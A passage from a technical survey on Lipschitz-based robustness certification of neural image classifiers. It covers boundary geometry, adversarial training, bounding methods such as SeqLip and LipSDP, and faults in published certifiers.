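Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary residual network, a ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network around a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes. They plotted the margin on a plane through the photograph, with one axis along $-\nabla M$, the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest, and the other along a random perpendicular direction. On the way to the boundary, the ResNet-56's margin falls about a hundred times as fast as the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network can fall in any direction.

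This is good evidence that the ordinary network is steep, but it is little evidence about how that steepness varies by direction. At the photograph itself, any smooth score has zero slope along the second axis, because that axis is perpendicular to the gradient. The plane can only show what happens farther out, such as whether the boundary bends towards the photograph along the second axis. One random axis is a very small sample for that purpose, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient.

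### Gradient length from image to image

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how steep ordinary networks are by computing the largest singular value of the Jacobian at many inputs. They tracked its average over the training data and its maximum, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score vector. Their upper bound was the layer product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers.

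For a ResNet-50 and 200,000 ImageNet photographs, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Even before training, the upper bound is around $10^{27}$. To find out where between the bounds the true constant might lie, Khromov and Singh looked for inputs where the network was steeper than at the training images. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet-18 had the largest Jacobian norms and evaluated the Jacobian at a million weighted averages of them. The norms were larger than at the training images, but by less than a factor of two. In another experiment, adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images raised the lower bound only slightly.

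Khromov and Singh conclude that the effective Lipschitz constant, their term for the constant on the region around the data, is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. That seems right for this region, but a certificate has to cover every perturbation in a ball, including those that lead to inputs unlike any photograph, and averaging photographs explores very few of these.

Their toy example, a small ReLU network trained to separate three classes of points on a square of side 10, can be checked much more thoroughly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at a million points across the square, while the layer product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the decision boundary. If large networks behave the same way, a local constant is not much smaller than the global one, because a ball wide enough to reach the boundary also contains some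 of the steepest points. However, the example has only two dimensions, and the networks in the ImageNet experiments are far too large to check this way.

Khromov and Singh record only the largest singular value at each input, so their measurements don't show how sensitivity depends on direction. Two networks with the same largest value can differ completely in the rest. One might stretch perturbations almost equally in hundreds of directions, while the other might stretch them in only one.

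### Many directions from one image

The earliest measurements to compare directions used random ones. Fawzi and colleagues report that their factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for random $m$-dimensional subspaces is very accurate for several state-of-the-art deep networks from 2016. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* reports similar success in predicting how much random noise deep image classifiers tolerate. The boundary is therefore far away in a typical direction, but these results don't show whether it is close in one direction or in many.

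Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, estimated how far images can be perturbed in different directions before a network's prediction changes. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data, here with perturbations of length 0.5. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, an optimizer searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until it had fifty. The optimizer can miss shorter perturbations, so the resulting distances are upper bounds.

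Paiton and colleagues report the accuracy of one ordinary and one adversarially trained network at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy on unperturbed images gives the share of the 100 images whose prediction does not change. The table subtracts this share from 100% to show the percentage of images for which the optimizer found the boundary within the stated distance.

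| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, linear interpolation between the rows gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 in the first (nearest) direction and 0.17 in the tenth, which is only about 1.6 times as far. Brau and colleagues' distance of 0.07 for a single photograph looks fairly typical, since almost half of these images have a boundary within 0.1.

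A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the first direction, so no direction perpendicular to the first reaches it. With ten classes, each class has nine rivals, so there are at most nine such directions, apart from small effects of the limits on pixel values. But Paiton and colleagues found fifty for every image. The region where the prediction stays the same must therefore be closed off on many sides, either because the boundary bends around the image or because it has several separate pieces.

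This also shows that the slope at an image is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. The margin has one gradient there, and the squared slopes in fifty mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most the squared length of that gradient. The typical slope among the fifty is therefore at most about a seventh of the steepest slope. Yet the boundary is close in dozens of directions along which the margin starts out nearly flat, as it did for the point near the tip of the ellipse.

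This is consistent with the results on random noise. The ordinary network can tolerate a lot of random noise even though its boundary is close in at least fifty independent directions, because the space has 3,072 dimensions and on average only 1.6% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those fifty directions.

Paiton and colleagues go further and argue that the boundary stays close throughout the subspace these directions span. They sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and found that the average distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly as the number of dimensions increases. This evidence is weaker, partly because they counted only boundary points that are valid images. For the ordinary network, this criterion may keep as few as 40% of the sampled directions, so the averages may omit those in which the boundary is farthest away. A flat boundary would also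 produce slow growth, because the typical distance to it in an $m$-dimensional subspace that contains the nearest boundary point grows only as $\sqrt m$.

### Curvature of the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues needed an assumption about curvature to extend their result from linear classifiers to deep networks. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies on one side of it. They define the boundary's curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. A flat boundary has curvature zero, because balls of any size fit.

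The theorem requires the curvature to be very small. For random 250-dimensional subspaces and images with 3,072 input values, the smallest ball needs a radius of about 80 times the boundary distance $D$ for the result to hold with 80% probability. For a single random line, the required radius is more than 16 million times $D$.

The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured suggest that real boundaries are far from meeting this requirement. Suppose that the boundary with one rival class is at distance $D$ in one direction and at distance $t$ in a perpendicular one. A ball of radius $R$ that touches the nearest boundary point from the image's side must not contain the other point, and by Pythagoras this means

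$$R \le \frac{D^2 + t^2}{2D}.$$

With $t = 1.6D$, the radius can be at most $1.8D$. The nearest and tenth directions could lead to different rival classes, and the inequality would then not apply. But with fifty directions and nine rival classes, at least six directions must lead to the same class, so some boundary must be strongly curved or close to the image in several separate places.

The predictions of Fawzi and colleagues can be accurate even if their assumption fails, because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary. It depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, and a bend that occurred in only a few directions would have little effect in a random subspace.

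Direct measurements of curvature support this explanation. Paiton and colleagues computed the principal curvatures at points on the boundary, which describe how sharply it bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions tangent to it. Each curvature is the second derivative of the score difference $F_i - F_j$ along one of these directions, divided by the length of the score difference's gradient. ReLU networks are piecewise linear and have no useful second derivatives, so the researchers used networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative. They examined 50 images and ten adversarial directions for each.

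At every point, the decision boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bends much more sharply within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. It is also more curved between an image and its adversarial versions than between two ordinary test images.

### Where the anisotropy comes from

Some dependence on direction is unavoidable, because a classifier has to react to the features that distinguish the classes and should ignore the rest. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) introduces a dataset that isolates this effect. Each artificial image contains one fixed pattern $v$, added for one class and subtracted for the other, and the rest of the image is random noise perpendicular to $v$. The best possible classifier is linear and has a slope only along $v$, so its anisotropy comes entirely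 from the data.

The same experiment shows that the architecture also affects which directions a network learns to use. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created many versions of the dataset, each with a different wave pattern as $v$. These versions are all the same problem in rotated coordinates. They trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images per version, with noise three times as strong as the pattern. Almost all the networks classified their training images nearly perfectly, but on new images even DenseNet, a very large network, did well for only a few of the patterns, and simple logistic regression did better.

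Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring pixels and shrink the image, are a major cause of this variation. Averaging two neighbouring pixels preserves a change that brightens both, but cancels a change that brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. A network that averages early on is therefore less sensitive to fine alternating patterns even before training. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the differences between patterns largely disappeared.

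They also found a way to measure this preference without training. For a network $f$ with random initial weights, the average squared slope along a unit vector $v$ is

$$v^\top C\, v, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big],$$

where the average runs over the random weights. The eigenvectors of $C$, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are what they call neural anisotropy directions. In a simplified linear model with a pooling layer, these are wave patterns, ordered by how well they survive the averaging. For real architectures the directions are more complicated, and each architecture has its own set. The networks' accuracy on the artificial datasets falls steadily from the first of these directions to the last. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on real photographs, have the strongest preferences.

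Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that these preferences also influence what networks learn from real images. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues marked the class of each training image with a weak artificial signal. A ResNet-18 relied on the signal and did badly on normal test images when the signal lay along the first anisotropy directions, but it made little use of the signal and did almost as well as usual when the signal lay along the last ones. In the second, they reversed the order of the directions in every image, so that the component along the first direction moved to the last, and so on. This change of coordinates destroys no information, and the networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped considerably.

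An architecture without a preferred direction would have performed equally well in both coordinate systems. But the experiments don't directly measure the slopes of trained networks. They compute the directions from random initial weights and use the trained classifier's accuracy as evidence of how those directions influence it.

Training also changes how steep a network is overall. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a small dataset of one-dimensional digit signals. The largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs grew 63-fold in a network with 256 units per layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. They saw similar behaviour with a squared-error loss, so the growth does not seem specific to the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger scores even after every prediction is correct.

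Sensitivity also depends on how hard the data is to fit. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gradients get steeper as the networks get wider, until the networks are just large enough to fit the training data. Beyond that width, they get less steep again. Randomly shuffling some of the CIFAR-10 labels also makes networks steeper if they are large enough to memorize the wrong labels. These results do not show whether the added steepness is concentrated in a few directions.

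### What adversarial training changes

In Paiton and colleagues' data, adversarial training moves the boundary roughly eight times farther away. The median distance rises from about 0.11 to 0.84 in the first direction and from about 0.17 to 1.5 in the tenth. The ratio between the two directions hardly changes, from 1.6 to 1.8. At least among these ten directions, adversarial training mainly enlarges the safe region without making it noticeably rounder. It also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.25% to 90.83%.

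Adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. The effect is largest in adversarial directions and smaller in random subspaces, as expected from a method that trains on adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training affected the distance to the boundary and its curvature far more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

Adversarial training also changes the mix of nearby classes that the fifty directions lead to. The mix becomes more even for eight of the ten classes and less even for birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between how close two classes are and how similar they are in meaning, because the nearest boundaries in an ordinary network more often belong to similar classes.

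None of these improvements comes with a guarantee. The adversarially trained network may well be robust at radius 0.5 for most images, but adversarial training does not provide the upper bound on the network's slope that a certificate needs.

### What sampled gradients cannot show

Measured gradients can't fill this gap either, however many there are. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over all inputs, so the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on it. In Khromov and Singh's toy example, the training points give 135.8 and a denser sample gives 144.2. Using the first value instead of the second would make every certified radius at least 6% too large, because 144.2 is also only a lower bound.

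A million points leave few gaps in two dimensions, but they cover almost none of the space of images. A ball of radius 0.5 takes up less than one part in $10^{4000}$ of the cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images. If the score had a deep, steep dip inside such a ball, no feasible number of random samples from the cube would be likely to find it. Sampling near the training data finds more relevant places, but Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating the Jacobian at all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take almost as much computation as training the network.

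A targeted search is more efficient. Luo and colleagues suggest adjusting the input step by step to increase the gradient length, using the same optimizers that train networks. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it still gives only a lower bound. They use it to check proofs, since it can show that a claimed Lipschitz constant is too small but cannot prove that one is correct. For example, earlier papers gave the constant for softmax as 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/2 and find no steeper point numerically.

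Lower bounds are still useful for judging how much a better upper bound could achieve. If the margin falls with an average slope of $s$ anywhere, its global constant is at least $s$, so no certificate based on that constant can exceed $M/s$ at an input with margin $M$. For the ResNet-56 of Brau and colleagues, $s$ is about 146. If the same two classes compete at another image with a margin of 5, even the exact global constant can certify a radius of at most 0.034.

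## Why computed global bounds exceed the true constant

The limit of 0.034 for the ResNet-56 of Brau and colleagues assumes that the network's exact global constant is known. In practice, one has only a computed upper bound $K$, so the looseness ratio also includes the factor $K/L_{\text{glob}}$, which is the same for every input.

### The layer product bound

Take two inputs $y$ and $z$ and follow them through a network with $n$ layers. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant $L_1$, its two outputs are at most $L_1\|y-z\|_2$ apart. The second layer increases that distance at most by the factor $L_2$, and so on, which gives

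$$\|F(y)-F(z)\|_2 \le L_1 L_2\cdots L_n\,\|y-z\|_2.$$

The individual factors are easy to find. In a linear layer $Wx+b$, the bias $b$ cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the constant is the largest singular value of $W$, or spectral norm, written $\|W\|$. Convolutions are linear layers too. ReLU and max-pooling have a constant of 1. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, Luo and colleagues correct the published value of 1 to 1/4. The old value still gives valid guarantees, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it makes the bound about a million times larger than 1/4 would.

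### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose that a network applies these two matrices in turn:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each layer's matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but the true constant is 10. The first layer stretches only the first coordinate and the second layer stretches only the second, so no component of a perturbation is stretched twice. Adding ReLU units between the layers doesn't change this, because they can set a coordinate to zero but can't move it onto the other axis.

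The anisotropy of the individual layers causes this loss, even though the network as a whole stretches every direction equally. If $W_2$ were $\text{diag}(10,1)$ instead, the network would be extremely anisotropic, but the product bound of 100 would be exact. The mismatch can't arise between matrices that stretch all directions by the same amount, which is one reason to build networks from orthogonal layers.

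### Units that are never active together

A ReLU unit passes a small change on if its input is positive and blocks it if its input is negative. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is therefore linear, with the Jacobian

$$W_n D_{n-1} W_{n-1}\cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The product bound covers every pattern of ones and zeros, including patterns that no input produces.

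The function $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices are a column and a row with entries $1$ and $-1$, each with norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Here the first matrix's output lies exactly along the direction the second stretches most, so the slope would be 2 if both units were active. But one unit is active only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$.

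The biases determine which activation patterns occur. The function $\text{ReLU}(x+1)-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the same weights, but both of its units are active between $-1$ and $1$, where its slope is 2. A method that uses only the weights can't distinguish the two functions, so it has to return at least 2 for both.

### Errors that multiply with depth

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how these errors accumulate. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on an artificial function of two variables. With only two inputs, searching a fine grid for the steepest point gives a close estimate of the true constant. They also tested SeqLip, their improvement on the product bound.

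| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound / grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From four layers to ten, the networks' steepness grows less than threefold, while the product bound grows almost 600-fold. This gap can arise without a large error at any single layer. Ten linear layers have nine ReLU layers between them, and overestimating by a factor of slightly more than 2 at each one compounds to a factor of more than 1,000.

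Computing the constant exactly is impractical for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two linear layers. They choose the weights so that every pattern $\sigma$ of active and inactive units can occur and the squared slope for that pattern is a quadratic function $\sigma^\top H\sigma$. Finding the largest slope then means maximising a convex quadratic function over all patterns, a problem already known to be NP-hard. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact algorithms, based on mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time.

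### Aligning singular vectors

The product bound is exact only if every layer's most stretched output lies along a direction $u_k$ that matches $v_{k+1}$, the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions are singular vectors of the two weight matrices, and the ReLU units between the layers can only keep or drop individual coordinates. SeqLip calculates how much of the stretch can remain given these constraints.

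SeqLip first factors each weight matrix as $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, where $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values. It then splits the network at every matrix except the first and last, giving a factor of $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ to the part on each side, so that each part contains one ReLU layer. For each part, it finds the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm, and it multiplies these norms together. The example with $\text{diag}(10,1)$ and $\text{diag}(1,10)$ has only one ReLU layer, so no split is needed and SeqLip gives the exact answer of 10.

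Scaman and Virmaux also calculate SeqLip's gain in the ideal case where each layer has one dominant direction, unrelated to those of the other layers. The best pattern keeps only the coordinates where $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ have the same sign, or only those where the signs differ. For random directions in a large layer, this leaves a fraction $1/\pi$ of the stretch. With five linear layers, SeqLip would then tighten the product bound by a factor of $\pi^4$, or about 97.

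SeqLip tightens the bound much less for trained networks. In the ten-layer network, it reduces the bound by a factor of 7.8, or about 1.26 per ReLU layer. For AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, it reduces the product bound from 36 million to about 5.5 million. Searching all activation patterns is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent and keep only the largest singular values.

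### The semidefinite program LipSDP

Splitting a network into parts discards information about how they fit together. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) instead treats all layers at once. Its method, LipSDP, is easiest to understand for a network with one hidden layer.

Take two inputs that differ by $\delta$. The input of hidden unit $i$ then changes by $p_i=(W_1\delta)_i$, and its output changes by some amount $q_i$. Because the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, $q_i$ lies between 0 and $p_i$, so $q_i(p_i-q_i)\ge0$. LipSDP looks for a number $\rho$ and multipliers $t_i\ge0$ such that

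$$\rho\|\delta\|_2^2-\|W_2q\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i t_i\,q_i(p_i-q_i)\qquad\text{for all vectors }\delta\text{ and }q.$$

In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative. The change in the scores, $W_2q$, therefore has length at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|\delta\|_2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid bound. The inequality is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. That matrix depends linearly on $\rho$ and the $t_i$, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global optimum standard solvers can find.

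In the diagonal example, $\rho=100$ works with $t_1=1$ and $t_2=100$. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is $(10\delta_1-q_1)^2+100(\delta_2-q_2)^2$, which is never negative, so the bound is again exactly 10. This version, LipSDP-Neuron, uses one multiplier per unit. A faster version, LipSDP-Layer, uses one multiplier for a whole layer. Its best choice in the example is $t=50.5$, which gives a bound of 50.5, about halfway between the true constant and the product bound.

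LipSDP does not detect impossible activation patterns, however. The biases don't appear in the inequality, so for $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ it still returns 2.

On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and came very close to the norm $\|W_6W_5\cdots W_1\|$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues consider this norm a lower bound on the true constant and conclude that their estimate is nearly exact. But for ReLU networks, the norm is the slope where every unit is active. If no input activates them all, the norm can exceed the true constant, as in the last example, where the norm is 2 and the constant is 1. The close match does show that the estimate can hardly be improved without using the biases.

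With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues also bounded a network with 50,000 units in 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, but this reintroduces the product bound's error at every cut.

### Extending the program to larger networks

Later work tries to reduce this computation without losing the links between layers. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) show that dropping the links entirely separates the program into one small problem per layer. The solution of each is the squared spectral norm of that layer's weights, so the result is the product bound again.

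*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that most entries of LipSDP's large matrix are zero to replace its one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound therefore stays the same, and the speed advantage over LipSDP grows with network depth.

The ECLipsE method goes through the network layer by layer and carries matrices forward instead of a single number. In the diagonal example, a matrix can record that the first layer stretches one axis by 10 and the other by 1, while a single number keeps only the 10. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

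*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares these methods on small random networks with five inputs and two outputs. SeqLip gave no result for networks with as few as five layers. LipSDP was reasonably accurate, but the computation it needed rose quickly with network size. A fast version of ECLipsE finished almost instantly because each of its steps has a closed-form solution. The paper's most accurate method matched or improved on LipSDP-Neuron and scaled far better, but part of this advantage may come from bounding the slope only within a limited region, where the constant can be smaller.

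Semidefinite programs still require more computation than multiplying norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the product bound.

### Bounding differences between class scores

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, give up some of LipSDP's accuracy for a bound cheap enough to use during training. Their method, LipLT, starts from the identity $\text{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$. With one hidden layer and no biases, this splits the network into a linear part and a remainder:

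$$W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)=\tfrac12W_2W_1x+\tfrac12W_2|W_1x|.$$

The bound is therefore $\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$. The first term uses the norm of the combined matrix, so it accounts for mismatched directions, while the second is half the product bound. In the diagonal example, the sum is $5+50=55$. Deeper networks need a recursion, and the number of matrix norms it computes grows with the square of the depth, though a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. In a plain ReLU network, each hidden layer lets LipLT reduce the product bound by at most a factor of two.

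The other improvement is to apply this bound directly to the difference $F_i-F_j$ for each pair of classes. The usual shortcuts are to multiply the constant $L$ of the whole score vector by $\sqrt2$, or add the two scores' constants, $L_i+L_j$. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues compared all three methods on convolutional networks, using LipLT for each and averaging over all pairs of classes.

| Dataset | $\sqrt2L$ | $L_i+L_j$ | Difference bounded directly |
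|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 420 | 213 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 60.4 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

On MNIST, the product bound gives 2,760 for $\sqrt2L$ and 266 for the difference between scores. Bounding the difference therefore helps at least as much as replacing the product bound with LipLT, and doing both reduces the value 43-fold. The gain from bounding differences shows that much of these networks' sensitivity is shared across several scores, as in the earlier example where both scores contained the term $100y$. The gain from LipLT is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere, because training penalised exactly the bounds that LipLT computes.

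For the MNIST network at radius 1.58, certified accuracy is barely 1% with the product bound and 63.4% with LipLT. The network is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the computed bound. Accuracy under attack is 88.0%, so about 25% of the test images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Even with the better bounds, a conventionally trained MNIST network with 99.0% accuracy had a certified accuracy of 0.0% at the same radius. A tighter bound also does not always lead to better training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached a certified accuracy of 18.0% at radius 0.14, while Leino and colleagues' method, which uses the product bound, reached 22.4%. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues describe their result as on par with the best, which seems generous. They also acknowledge that the number of pairs becomes a burden with many classes, since ten classes make 45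 pairs but 200 make 19,900.

### Attention layers

All these methods assume that each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that attention is the exception among standard layers. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, replaces each token (a vector representing a word or an image patch) with a weighted average of all tokens. Its slope is unbounded because the weights depend on the inner products between tokens.

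To see why, take three tokens that are single numbers and set all learned weights to 1. The new value of token $i$ is then

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{x_ix_j}x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_ix_j}}.$$

With tokens $0$, $100$ and $-100$, every product involving the first token is zero, so its three attention weights are equal and its new value is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its products with the other two become 10 and $-10$, almost all the weight goes to the second token, and the new value is about 100. The average slope over that step is about 1,000. With tokens $0$, $1{,}000$ and $-1{,}000$, a step of only 0.01 changes the output by about 1,000, so the average slope is about 100,000. Making the tokens ten times as large makes the layer a hundred times as steep, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for tokens of every size.

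The softmax step that turns the products into weights has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, but its inputs are products of tokens, and multiplication has no finite Lipschitz constant when both factors are unbounded.

Transformers can still be certified. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the tokens computed from them are also bounded. If no token is larger than $R$, the layer has a finite constant that grows roughly with $R^2$. Certifying a transformer therefore requires either a proven limit on token size at every attention layer or a form of attention whose constant is finite for tokens of any size. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before attention, limits token size, but it is very steep where a token's entries are almost equal. With the common stabilising term of $10^{-5}$ in its denominator, its slope can reach about 316 before any learned scaling.

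### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

All the overestimates so far are loose but valid. An invalid bound is smaller than the true constant, so the resulting radius can contain adversarial examples. Invalid bounds are easy to miss because they look like unusually tight ones.

The power method, or power iteration, can underestimate a layer's norm if it stops early. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W^\top W$, rescales it to a unit vector $v$ and returns $\|Wv\|$, which is never more than $\|W\|$. For $\text{diag}(10,9)$ and a starting vector with equal entries, one step gives 9.62 instead of 10. If ten layers all had this error, the computed product would be 32% too low and the certified radius 48% too large. In practice, the product bound may be loose enough that the computed value still exceeds the network's true constant, but a proof can't rely on that.

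Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces $W$ with $W^\top W$, whose spectral norm is $\|W\|^2$, and repeats this step several times. At any stage it can compute the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the appropriate root then undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on $\|W\|$. For $\text{diag}(10,9)$, whose spectral norm is 10, the bound starts at 13.45 and falls to 11.34, 10.46 and 10.11 over three iterations. The bound is valid at every stage, but it is looser if the iteration stops early.

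Some of the more elaborate estimators can also underestimate the constant. SeqLip needs the largest value over all on/off patterns, and the gradient ascent it uses for large layers may miss that value. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out that SeqLip's result may therefore be too low.

LipSDP-Network, the most ambitious version of LipSDP, has a different flaw. For every pair of units, it adds a constraint that the difference between the two output changes must lie between zero and the difference between the two input changes. Suppose both inputs rise by 1 while one unit is active and the other is not. The input changes are equal, but the outputs rise by 1 and 0, so the output changes differ by 1. The constraint therefore fails, and Abdeen and colleagues note published counterexamples to the resulting bounds. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use these constraints and remain valid.

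### Faults in certifiers

Even if a formula is correct, the program that evaluates it can contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable faults in the certifier that Leino and colleagues published.

The program's most serious flaw affected layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. This hardly changes the network's Lipschitz constant, but the program eventually computed a far smaller one. As a result, it certified almost the entire test set at radius 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, they found adversarial examples within the certified radius.

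The second fault was that the program certified any input for which all class scores are equal, at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third fault was that rounding caused the program to compute a constant of 0 for networks with very small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and used a program verifier to check its proof of correctness. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. It multiplies the norms of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between two rows of the last layer's weights.

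Even this certifier can issue false certificates, because its proof assumes that the network itself computes without rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples for all three image classifiers he tested. They occur only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, a search over ordinary images found none.

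An attacker who can choose the weights can make a verified certifier issue false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but on a real computer the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

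Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs on a computer has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant can't account for the error. Murray keeps the constant of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds the rounding error over the whole ball. The margin must then exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus an allowance for that error. The stricter condition lowers certified accuracy only slightly on every model he tested except the CIFAR-10 one, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovers most of the loss.

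## Certifying with a local constant

The bounds in the last section hold for every pair of inputs, but a certificate for one photograph needs only the local constant for a ball around it. The local constant never exceeds the global one, and it is easier to bound tightly because fewer ReLU units can switch on or off inside a small ball.

### Choosing the ball

Let $K(r)$ be a computed bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The margin can't reach zero within a distance of $M(x)/K(r)$, but this argument only holds inside the ball. The certified radius is therefore

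$$\min\left(r,\; \frac{M(x)}{K(r)}\right).$$

Any ball gives a valid certificate, though perhaps a poor one. The only difficulty is finding the best ball, because the right choice depends on the certified radius, which itself depends on the ball one analyses. This dependence does not make the proof circular, since no step assumes its own conclusion.

Enlarging the ball increases $r$ and can only lower $M(x)/K(r)$. The best choice is the largest $r$ for which

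$$r\,K(r) \le M(x).$$

The left-hand side grows with $r$, so the largest certifiable radius can be found by bisection, trying a larger ball if the inequality holds and a smaller one if it fails. Ten halvings narrow the search to about a thousandth of the initial range. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ requires no search, only a check that $\varepsilon K(\varepsilon)$ is below the margin.

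Bisection relies on $K(r)$ never decreasing as the ball grows. This is true of the exact constant but not of every computed bound. For one network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the bound for a ball of radius 1/625 is about 5% larger than the bound for the ball of radius 1/125 that contains it. Using the larger ball's bound for both fixes this, since a bound that holds in a ball also holds in every ball inside it.

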